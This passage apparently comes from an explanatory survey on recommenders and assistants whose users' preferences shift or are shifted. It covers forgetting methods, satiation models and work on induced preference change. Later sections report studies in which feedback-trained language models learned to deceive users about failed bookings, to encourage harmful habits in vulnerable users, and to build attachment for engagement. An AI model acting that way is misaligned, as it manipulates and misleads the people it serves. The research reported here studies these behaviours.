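With a ten-day window, each day at the new level of 5,900 steps replaces a day at 6,200, so the average falls by 30 steps each day. On the fourth day it reaches 6,080, below the Mixed set's 6,100, and the app switches. The switch would still take four days if Upward had worked for a year, but with a plain average it would take 183 days.

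A discounted average lets old results fade gradually:

new estimate = (1 − ρ) × old estimate + ρ × latest result

If ρ is 0.1, each result counts nine-tenths as much as the one after it. The estimate for Upward after n days is then 5,900 + 300 × 0.9ⁿ, which also drops below 6,100 on the fourth day.

A third method, change detection, keeps all the data until there are signs that the user has changed. The app might compare its average for the last ten days with its long-run average, and discard the older data if the gap exceeds a threshold. While the user stays the same, the app's estimates are as accurate as a long record allows.

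### The price of a short memory

These calculations leave out random variation, which makes estimates much noisier when the memory is short. Gray and colleagues simulated players' daily steps with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of very active days, fitted to a public Fitbit dataset. The distribution has a shape of 2.8 and a scale of 3,100, so its standard deviation is √2.8 × 3,100, or about 5,200 steps. An average of ten such days has a standard error of about 1,600 steps, which is 16 times Upward's original lead over Mixed.

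That overstates the noise for one person, because some of the spread in the dataset comes from differences between people. But even with the standard deviation of 2,000 assumed in earlier examples, a ten-day average has a standard error of about 630. If Upward still gives 6,200 steps and the app somehow knows that Mixed gives exactly 6,100, the ten-day average for Upward will be below 6,100 about 44% of the time. After the fall to 5,900, once the window contains only new days, the average will be above 6,100 about 38% of the time. The app would switch quickly, but often because of noise. The window would have to cover about 178 days for a 300-step fall to be twice the standard error, and the user may well change again in that time.

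The same noise limits change detection. If the threshold is twice the standard error, about 2% of ten-day windows trigger a false alarm about a drop in daily steps. When there is a real drop of 300 steps, the alarm rate rises to only 6%. A broken ankle that reduced the user's daily count by 3,000 steps would trigger the alarm almost every time. The method is therefore much better suited to detecting large changes.

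A sliding window also discards old results for options the app isn't using. After ten days of Upward, the window contains no results for Mixed or Downward. The app then has to try them again, which is useful if their results have changed, but it must keep doing so however bad their earlier results were.

### Forgetting only part of the model

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) designed *PEARL*, which is unrelated to the exercise trial of the same name, to avoid discarding knowledge that is still correct. In their example, a chat assistant's user changes her mind about how long answers should be, but not about how formal they should be. A sliding window or discounted average would weaken the evidence about both preferences.

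Their system picks one of several candidate answers and sees the user's rating for that answer only. It keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user:

new average error = 0.3 × old average error + 0.7 × latest error

If a user's average error is 0.1 and the system predicts a rating of 0.8 but gets 0.3, her average jumps to 0.38. An error larger than her average also makes the system less certain about the features of the answer it misjudged, by an amount proportional to the error squared. Its certainty about unrelated features stays the same. The system then picks the answer with the highest

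predicted rating + γ × average error × uncertainty

where γ sets how much it explores. It therefore explores most with users it predicts badly, and hardly at all with users it predicts well.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. After training the system, they reversed the ratings of half the users, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The new method's answers eventually averaged 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.601 for the same model without exploration, 0.560 for the best of three sliding windows and 0.542 for random choice. When nobody's ratings changed, the new method and the model without exploration did about equally well (0.681 and 0.684).

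The result is less impressive than it looks. The numbers come from the tenth pass through the same interactions, whereas a real person would give each rating once. After one pass, the new method did not significantly outperform the model without exploration (p = 0.118). The sliding windows were also a weak comparison, because they covered only 200 to 1,000 interactions, apparently counted across all users, which is less than one per person. Finally, the experiment reversed all of a person's ratings, whereas the change in the example is partial and the preference for formality survives.

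Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, personalise summaries of product reviews. Their user model is a set of weights, adding up to 1, for topics such as scent or packaging. When a user rates a summary, the system multiplies each topic's weight by

exp(η × (rating − her usual rating) × the topic's share of the summary)

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose scent and packaging each have a weight of 0.5, η is 1, and a summary that is 80% about scent gets a rating 0.3 above her usual one. The weight for scent rises to about 0.545. The system also gives every topic a small minimum weight. Without it, a topic whose weight reached zero could never recover, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

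To simulate drift, Roy and colleagues moved a user's true preference steadily from one topic to another. The system followed with a lag. A version that included some randomly chosen sentences recovered better than one that always picked the highest-scoring sentences, probably because the latter got less evidence about the new topic. The learning rate η shrinks as ratings accumulate, in proportion to 1/√(1 + ct), where t is the number of ratings and c is a constant. If c is 1, the rate falls to a tenth of its initial value after 99 ratings, so the system would follow a change in a user's second year much more slowly than one in her first week. In their study of 61 people, participants preferred the personalised summaries in 69.9% of comparisons. Those summaries were written for a given viewing scenario, so the study didn't test how well the system adapts to an individual user.

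Both tests simulated change that the system did not cause. The ratings reversed and the preference moved on a schedule that did not depend on what the system had shown the user, so neither test can measure how well the methods work when they cause the user to change.

### How much of the past to keep

Forgetting too much can be as harmful as forgetting too little. *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-Based Generative Recommender Systems* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this with real purchase histories. The recommender is a large language model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can retrain with little compute. One approach updates a single adapter whenever new data arrive, which gradually overwrites old preferences. Another trains a new adapter each time and adds it to all the earlier ones, which stay fixed.

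On Amazon reviews of musical instruments, taken in chronological order, adding up all the adapters gave rankings 27% less accurate than updating a single adapter. The gap was only 8% when each batch of data came from different users, so the old adapters seem to do the most harm when the same people return with new tastes. But much of the loss came from starting each new adapter from scratch. When each one started from the previous one's weights instead, adding them all up did 1.6% better than the single adapter.

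Yoo and colleagues' own method keeps one adapter and penalises it for moving away from its previous state. In a simplified version of the model, they show that each part of the adapter becomes

w × best fit to the new data + (1 − w) × old value, where w = σ² / (σ² + λ)

Here σ² measures how much information the new data contain about that part, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, a part with a σ² of 9 moves 90% of the way to its new value, and a part with a σ² of 0.25 moves 20% of the way. The model could therefore quickly update its estimate of a subscriber's taste in genres while retaining her preference for a certain brand, which rarely comes up. The method outperformed both alternatives on several datasets.

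*Learning Evolving Preferences* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty in a recommender that trains on each user's own device, which may not have room to store the user's full history. Both papers use existing logs, which don't show whether the recommendations caused the changes in taste.

### Satiation

Even a model that forgets perfectly shows only what an option is worth now. A film service can't use it to predict that a subscriber would enjoy science fiction again after a break, or that tonight's film will make tomorrow's less enjoyable. The service needs a response model to make those predictions. Such a model estimates how she will react to an option given what she has seen before.

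Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, propose one for satiation, the decline in enjoyment when someone has had a lot of the same thing. Each option has a satiation level s. Leaving out random variation, it changes as follows:

sₜ = γ × (sₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁)

reward = b − λ × sₜ

Here u is 1 if the system showed the option last time and 0 if it didn't. The number b is the option's value to someone who hasn't had it recently, λ is how strongly satiation reduces enjoyment, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that remains from one round to the next.

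Suppose a subscriber's enjoyment of science fiction has b = 10, λ = 4 and γ = 0.5, while a documentary is always worth 6. If she watches science fiction every evening, her enjoyment is 10, then 8, 7, 6.5 and so on, approaching 6. A service that always picks the best option for tonight will never show her a documentary, because science fiction always remains slightly ahead. In the long run, she would enjoy her evenings more with some variety:

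| Plan | Average enjoyment per evening |
|---|---|
| Science fiction every evening | 6.0 |
| Science fiction every other evening | 7.3 |
| Science fiction every third evening | 7.1 |

The service goes wrong because it ignores delayed effects. Each science-fiction film takes 2 points off the next evening's enjoyment of the genre, 1 point off the evening after that, and so on. On an evening when science fiction would score 6.5, choosing it gains half a point over a documentary but loses more than that on later evenings.

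Leqi and colleagues prove that picking the best option for now is still the right policy if all options are equally appealing and people tire of them and recover at the same rate. The service then rotates through all the options and doesn't need to measure how tired of them people are. When options differ, the service has to plan ahead, but perhaps not very far. In a simulation with five options and 30 rounds, computing the best complete plan took 27 minutes. Planning up to 15 rounds ahead took less than two seconds and produced about as much reward.

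Measuring satiation is harder. Leqi and colleagues' algorithm first shows each option many times in a row and estimates γ and λ from how quickly the reward falls. This phase lasts about T^(2/3) rounds out of T. With five genres and a year of evenings, the service would have to spend 51 evenings deliberately repeating genres, about ten in a row for each, to measure how quickly the subscriber gets bored.

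Their method also treats the first reward from an option as an exact measure of b, which is unrealistic when the reward is as noisy as daily steps. Each option has its own satiation level, so the model can't represent someone who avoids one pizzeria because they are tired of another. Leqi and colleagues tested the algorithm only on simulated users who follow these equations, and they call their model "just one plausible dynamic".

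### Habituation and recovery

*Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* uses a more general equation for how an option's effect wears off and returns. In its simplest form, each option has a freshness x, which changes each round:

xₜ₊₁ = A × xₜ + B × uₜ + K, kept between 0 and 1

As before, u is 1 if the system used the option and 0 if it didn't. The reward depends on x and on a fixed number θ, the part of the option's appeal that doesn't wear off.

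One of the options in the paper's first simulation has A = 0.6, B = −1 and K = 0.5. Using it once when it is completely fresh lowers x from 1 to 0.1, and using it again lowers x to 0. If the system then stops using it, x rises to 0.5, 0.8, 0.98 and finally 1. The option works 69% of the time when it is fresh and 55% of the time when it is worn out.

The simulation compared several algorithms over 20,000 choices between two such options. Algorithms based on sliding windows and discounted averages both did worse than picking at random. According to the paper, these algorithms are based on the assumption that rewards change rarely and for reasons unrelated to the algorithm's choices. In this simulation, all change was induced by the algorithm's choices. An algorithm that used the equation above to predict each option's freshness did much better than all the others.

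The paper's second simulation covered 1,000 days of health messages to 30 patients. The model was fitted to data from a five-month weight-loss trial, in which these patients received daily messages of five types, such as encouragement or facts about health. The simulated patients took about 1,000 more steps a day with the algorithm that predicted freshness than with the next best one. This time the discounted average beat random choice, but the sliding window still didn't.

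The figure of 1,000 steps is an estimate for patients who behave exactly as the algorithm assumes, so it is close to a best case. The algorithm had to learn θ and each option's initial freshness, but it was given A, B and K. The data behind the simulation are also a poor basis for measuring habituation, because the original trial followed a fixed programme in which everyone received the same type of message on the same day. If people walked less after the third message about motivation, they may have been tired of such messages or of the whole programme, and nobody was on a different schedule for comparison.

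Li and colleagues address part of this problem with an algorithm that also predicts freshness, but chooses messages by Thompson sampling and keeps the probability of each choice between a minimum and a maximum. They designed it for micro-randomised trials, in which researchers randomise each participant's treatment repeatedly, for example every time an app could send a prompt. The minimum is meant to provide enough data on every message to measure its average effect.

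In tests based on data from two such trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder, the algorithm achieved higher rewards than existing ones, and the limits on probabilities reduced its rewards only slightly. Li and colleagues prove that regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4). At that rate, the algorithm would need 16 times as many rounds to halve its average regret, so learning can be slow. Their method also assumes that the equation for freshness is known, that a message has the same basic effect on everyone, and that people differ only in how fresh the message is to them.

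### Tastes that grow with exposure

People can also come to like things more as they see more of them. Leqi and colleagues mention brand loyalty as an example that their model doesn't cover. We can represent it by reversing the sign of λ, so that exposure increases the reward. Suppose a different subscriber's enjoyment of science fiction starts at 5. If she watches a science fiction film every evening, her enjoyment rises to 7, then 8, then 8.5, approaching 9.

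With documentaries still worth 6, a service that picks the best option for tonight would never show her science fiction. Random exploration wouldn't help much either, because a single film would get a 5 and make documentaries look better. The service would discover the 9 only if it kept showing her something she didn't yet like. A response model could predict that her rating would rise with repeated viewing, so the service could also use it to plan changes in her taste.

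Satiation and growing tastes call for opposite policies, and the first two or three evenings may not reliably show which applies. Enjoyment also depends on the film, so a rise from 5 to 7 may only mean that the second film was better.

### When the assumed response is wrong

A response model can cause a lot of harm even if it gets the direction of the effect right. The first subscriber's enjoyment of science fiction dropped from 10 to 8 on the second evening. The service assumed that half her boredom would remain after each evening (γ = 0.5), so it alternated between genres. But the same drop would occur if 90% of it remained (γ = 0.9) and λ were 2.2 instead of 4. Her boredom would then build up over weeks, and the best regular schedule would include science fiction only about once every eight evenings.

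We can compare the alternating plan with a service that makes no assumptions about boredom. This second service picks whichever genre has the higher average over the last ten evenings, and tries a genre again when it has no recent results for it. In the long run, the subscriber's average enjoyment per evening would be:

| | Boredom fades quickly (γ = 0.5) | Boredom lingers (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
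| Alternating plan | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Ten-evening window | 6.4 | 5.9 |

The response model gains almost a point per evening if the assumption is right, but loses more than two and a half points if the assumption is wrong. In that case, the subscriber would be better off with only documentaries.

The service could limit the damage by comparing its predictions with what happens. If boredom lingers, by the fourth science-fiction evening of the alternating plan the model predicts 8.7 while she gets 5.6. An error tracker like Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's would detect a gap that large, and the service could return to a simple window until it had a better model. Leqi and colleagues' algorithm has no such check, because it doesn't update its estimates of γ and λ after the initial phase.

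A service with a correct model can also stop collecting the evidence that supports it. If boredom does fade quickly, the alternating plan soon produces the same rating for science fiction every time, about 8.7. A user who never tires of the genre and always rates it 8.7 would produce the same records. If the subscriber's boredom later began to fade more slowly, her rating would fall, but the service couldn't tell whether she needed longer breaks or now liked science fiction less. It would have to vary the schedule to find out, which is another reason to keep some randomness of the kind Li and colleagues require.

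Response models also have more to learn. With five genres, a window needs five averages, while Leqi and colleagues' model needs fifteen numbers, ten of which describe changes over time. To tell γ = 0.5 from γ = 0.9, the service could show her science fiction three evenings in a row. Her enjoyment on the third evening would be 7 if γ = 0.5 and 6.2 if γ = 0.9. If her enjoyment of individual films varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the service would need about 25 such runs, each after a long enough break, before the difference was twice its standard error. A service could learn faster by pooling data from many subscribers, but it would have to assume that they all get bored in much the same way.

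## Systems that score better by changing the user

One subscriber in the last section rated science fiction 5 at first and documentaries 6, but came to like science fiction more each time she watched it. Suppose a service can predict this growth and judges each plan by the sum of her ratings:

| Evenings counted | Documentaries every evening | Science fiction every evening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
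| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 |
| 30 | 180 | 262 |

If the service adds up her ratings over three or more evenings, its best plan is to turn her into a science fiction fan. This can happen without the designer intending it. The designer asks for the highest total of ratings, but later ratings depend on her taste, which depends on what she has watched. An algorithm that searches for the highest total will therefore find plans that work by changing her taste. It needs only data in which a run of science fiction leads to higher ratings, not an explicit representation of taste.

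This subscriber ends up enjoying her evenings more and may be glad of the change. But any change that makes a user easier to please raises the same sum, and any change that makes her easier to predict raises a score based on accuracy. Simple retraining settles at a stable point without searching for such gains, but a system that plans ahead searches for them.

### Influence without planning

An obvious precaution is to reward a system only for immediate results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether this works by giving learning algorithms a game with two moves. Cooperating loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next, while defecting does neither. Cooperating is like giving up some reward now to make a user easier to please later. An algorithm that counts only the current round should always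 defect.

Ordinary algorithms that learn only from immediate rewards rarely cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several copies of an algorithm at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the algorithms often learned to cooperate. Each copy still learned only from immediate rewards, but copies that happened to cooperate tended to score higher by the time of selection, so they were copied more often. A company that tests several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most viewing makes a similar selection, even if each recommender is trained only to get the next click.

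Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward from each move, kept cooperating in three of five runs without any such selection. Because it usually repeats its last move, most of the rewards it recorded for cooperating included the benefit of earlier cooperation. A recommender that mostly shows science fiction could produce estimates skewed in the same way, since it tests the genre mainly on people who have been watching it.

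Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing an article on a topic always increases a reader's interest in it. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the results don't measure how easily real readers' interests change. But the stated goal was accuracy with either training method, and switching methods was enough to increase the drift.

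To remove the incentive, they moved the copies between separate environments after every step, so that if a copy invested in one environment, another copy would get the benefit. This brought cooperation in the game close to its usual level, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

### Forecasting the change and penalising it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that designers should forecast how a recommender will change its users before they release it. Their model learns from past menus and choices how people's preferences move, then simulates the same people with a new recommender. It compares the result with two baselines: the preferences people started with, and those they would develop if the recommendations were random. The researchers then train the recommender on a score with three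 parts:

score = value of her picks by her current preferences + value by her initial preferences + value by her preferences under random recommendations

A film that appeals only to the person the recommender has created gets little credit from the last two terms.

They tested this on simulated users who partly adopt whatever preferences the menus are likely to satisfy. People with certain preferences also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving everyone towards those preferences. A system's horizon is the number of future steps it counts:

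| Value of users' picks, judged by | One-step horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the value of users' picks, judged by their initial preferences, had become slightly negative. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, though a company that depends on engagement for revenue probably wouldn't.

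A real service can't observe preferences directly, so they repeated the test with a model given only menus and choices. The penalty still worked. But for the recommender without a penalty, the model estimated a total of 7.17 across the three rows, when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it badly underestimated the harm done by the worse one, and a real service would have no true figure to check the estimate against.

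### Which version of the user counts

Both baselines protect the user as she was, or as she would have become without the system. That is only right if those versions of her should decide. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model for this question, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world outside the user
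- Θ, her possible cognitive states, which include her preferences, beliefs and moods
- A, the actions the system can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the rating that the user in cognitive state θ gives to that step

A standard Markov decision process has one reward function. When the user can change, each version of the user has her own reward function, and she can use it to rate steps that happen while the user is in a different state. The designer has to decide which versions' ratings to add up.

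One of their examples is an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. If the trainer nudges her to work out, she becomes energised, and if it leaves her alone, she is tired again. When she is energised she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired and won't want them:

| | Trainer nudges her | Trainer leaves her alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana's rating | −100 | 10 |
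| Energised Diana's rating | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the trainer makes one decision a day for three days, and Diana is tired at the start:

| Whose ratings count | Total if it nudges every day | Total if it never nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Diana as she is each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Diana as she is at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Diana as she was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Diana as she would have been without the trainer | −300 | 30 |
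| Energised Diana, as her "better self" | 300 | −300 |

The first two rules and the last favour nudging Diana, and the other two favour leaving her alone. Carroll and colleagues consider three more rules, all of which leave her alone. One counts only the immediate rating. Another forbids the system to alter how her preferences develop. The third, which they call ParetoUD, allows a plan only if every version of her rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, and it rules out nudging because Diana rates nudging lower when she is tired.

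Carroll and colleagues give exactly the same numbers to the case of Bob, in which conspiracy theories replace the nudges. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who always wants more. Because the numbers are the same, any general rule based on them that gets Diana off the couch also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If we want to help Diana and protect Bob, no such rule can do both.

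The argument is sound, but it depends on the world outside Diana having only one state. This means she can't get fitter, so her tired self has no reason to put up with a nudge. Suppose tired Diana rates the nudge itself at −10 but the fitness it brings at 30. She then prefers being nudged (20) to being left alone (10), her energised self agrees, and even ParetoUD allows it. Even on evenings when they don't want the reminder, many people who install an exercise app probably still want to get fitter.

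The numbers also don't show that Diana may have asked for a trainer, while Bob never asked anyone to change his beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could distinguish the two cases, but doubt that designers can collect all the relevant information. Their objection is strong for a social feed, which can influence people's hobbies, politics and much else, but weaker for an app with one declared purpose.

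Such an app can go wrong even if it pursues the goal that its user had at the start, as another of their examples shows. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI system makes him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, and he now drinks two. By his original standard, this is a complete success, and his rating of his situation rises from −1 to 0. But Charlie now thinks he should drink three and worries about it, so he rates the same situation at −5.

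The remaining candidate is what the user would endorse on reflection. Carroll and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Bob's conversion would presumably fail this test, and Diana's workouts would pass. But nobody can put a user into that state and ask her. Existing methods learn from what people say and do, which also reflects their moods, biases and mistaken beliefs. So designers would have to guess what she would endorse, and their own values would influence the guess.

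### Limits on influence

No general rule gives the right answer in every case, so designers can also try to limit influence directly. A short horizon removes the incentive for changes that take longer to raise ratings. Over H days, daily nudges score 100H − 200 by Diana's ratings at the time, and leaving her alone scores 10H, so nudging becomes the better plan at three days. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with one irreversible change. If the user's long-run average rating is higher after the change than under any plan without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change, because the initial loss happens only once and the higher ratings continue.

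A short horizon can also encourage influence that does harm later. Suppose a misleading headline keeps a reader for 12 minutes instead of 10, but she trusts the service less and stays 3 minutes less the next day. A service that counts only the first day will use the headline, even though it loses a minute of reading over the two days. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. Short horizons also don't suit apps that people adopt in order to change, because they don't reward building a lasting habit. The 24-hour reward in the PEARL exercise trial had this problem.

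Penalties measured from a baseline are an even worse fit. Suppose a new user of an exercise app rates an evening run at 2 and an evening on the sofa at 6, and after two months of running she would rate a run at 8. Scored only by her ratings at the time, running ends up ahead. But the penalised score from 2022 also adds the ratings of her initial self and of the self she would have been without the app. If both of those selves still rate a run at 2 and the sofa at 6, a run scores 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 and an evening on the sofa scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, so by this score the app should leave her on the sofa. The designers could add "comes to enjoy exercise" to the changes they accept as safe, but then they have to decide which changes are welcome, and the baseline was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

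Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving the system no credit for what it gains through a change in the user's preferences, though they don't penalise the change itself. The system scores each action as if the user's preferences would develop the way they would after some default action.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The agent they propose scores the short way as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, a film service designed like this would score future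 science-fiction evenings at 5 and stay with documentaries, but it would follow the subscriber's taste if she became a science-fiction fan by going to the cinema.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the news service that Krueger and colleagues had simulated. Accuracy was similar and readers' preferences drifted more slowly, but they still drifted, because people in that simulation grow to like whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues therefore stress that the method is safe only if preferences are stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be harmful. If the articles that interest someone most also radicalise her, a recommender can harm her even with no incentive to change her.

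The method also needs an estimate of how preferences would have developed otherwise. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't estimate the effect it requires, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions about the user.

For an exercise app scored on steps, this approach is less restrictive than a penalty. The app would get credit for the walk that today's message prompts, but not for later walks the user takes because she has come to enjoy walking. It would have no incentive to prevent that enjoyment or to choose messages that build it.

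### Consent

Consent could supply the information missing from Diana's and Bob's cases. A user could say which changes she wants, and the system could pursue only those. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to express this, because its users rate the system's actions rather than how those actions change them. They suggest that adding "meta-preferences", or preferences about such changes, would help represent autonomy and legitimate influence.

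The timing of a user's consent matters. Bob would consent after his conversion, so agreement that follows the influence is poor evidence that the influence was acceptable. Agreement given beforehand can conflict with what the user later wants. In another example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would let her earlier self control her, but obeying would make the instruction useless on the only occasion when she needed it.

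Alice could settle part of this in advance by deciding how she may cancel the instruction. If cancelling takes effect after a day, a craving will usually have passed by then, but a real change of mind will remain. Consent should also cover the methods, since Charlie wanted to drink more water but never agreed to become anxious about it.

An exercise app can combine these limits. The user names the change she wants and the kinds of message she accepts, and the app measures her steps instead of her approval. Every few months, it stops prompting her for a while and then asks whether she wants to continue, because her answer is better evidence when she hasn't been prompted recently. None of this guarantees that she will be glad of the result, but it gives her several chances to stop. Users of a general chat assistant rarely sign up for any particular change, so they have much less to consent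 to.

### Chat assistants that learn from approval

Developers can train a chat assistant on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the possible effects of this training, using a small language model and simulated users. In one set of conversations, users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement of the harmful habit. The model learned to recognise the 2% from the information it had about them and encouraged their habits, while still responding appropriately to the others.

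Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no difference between this model and the original. In other conversations, where all users gave exploitable ratings, the model learned to say that a failed travel booking had succeeded. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and began to talk people out of the trip. Adding safety training data also did little, even when it made up 75% of the data.

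The results from Williams and colleagues are good evidence that approval can reward manipulation, but weaker evidence that a model will learn to change its users. Most of the gains came from matching answers to weaknesses that users already had, in conversations of one or two turns. The closest case to induced change involved simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to push them towards it because, in the simulation, those who went ahead became happier and gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. Training over as many as ten steps also did not significantly increase harmful behaviour, though they attribute this to unstable training.

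### How chat assistants change real users

Better evidence about real people comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to one that tried hard to befriend the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults had a short conversation every weekday with a version chosen at random. The table shows how far the two friendlier versions scored above the two colder ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

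| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended, whole month | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future, after the month | +5.8 |

Over time, people liked the friendly versions slightly less and the cold ones more, yet the friendly versions left them wanting more AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "liking" and "wanting". They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person will come to like the AI less while wanting it more.

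The study itself may have caused some of the pattern. Sadness at parting rose in all groups, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People also only reported their future intentions, which might not lead to more use.

After a month, there was no detectable difference between the friendly and cold versions in their effects on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are consistent with only small average effects, though a few vulnerable people could still have been harmed. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had one conversation, the AI's friendliness had no detectable effect on their wish for companionship a month later.

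Personalisation also had little effect in this trial. Half the participants had a version that could use their earlier conversations, and they clearly noticed. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100, while the other half rated theirs at 33. But memory did not make the AI more engaging, likeable or helpful, and did not affect health. It made people see the AI as more like a friend by 3 points, compared with 14 points for a friendly manner.

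Kirk and colleagues fixed each version's manner in advance, so no system in the trial learned to create attachment. But a developer who chose between the versions by first-session ratings would pick a friendly one for its 11-point lead, most of which later disappears. A developer who measured after a month how much people wanted to come back would probably pick a friendly one too. Measuring over a longer period would help only if the score included something users care about apart from the conversations, such as their health, which friendliness did not measurably affect.

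An assistant might also gain by making the alternatives less appealing. In the longitudinal part of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people discussed personal situations with an assigned AI every other day for three weeks. Talking to other people came to feel harder and less satisfying for those assigned a sycophantic AI, which tends to agree with its users and validate them. If talking to friends becomes harder, a user may turn to the assistant more often even though it has not improved. Its usage figures would rise without showing what had happened to her friendships.
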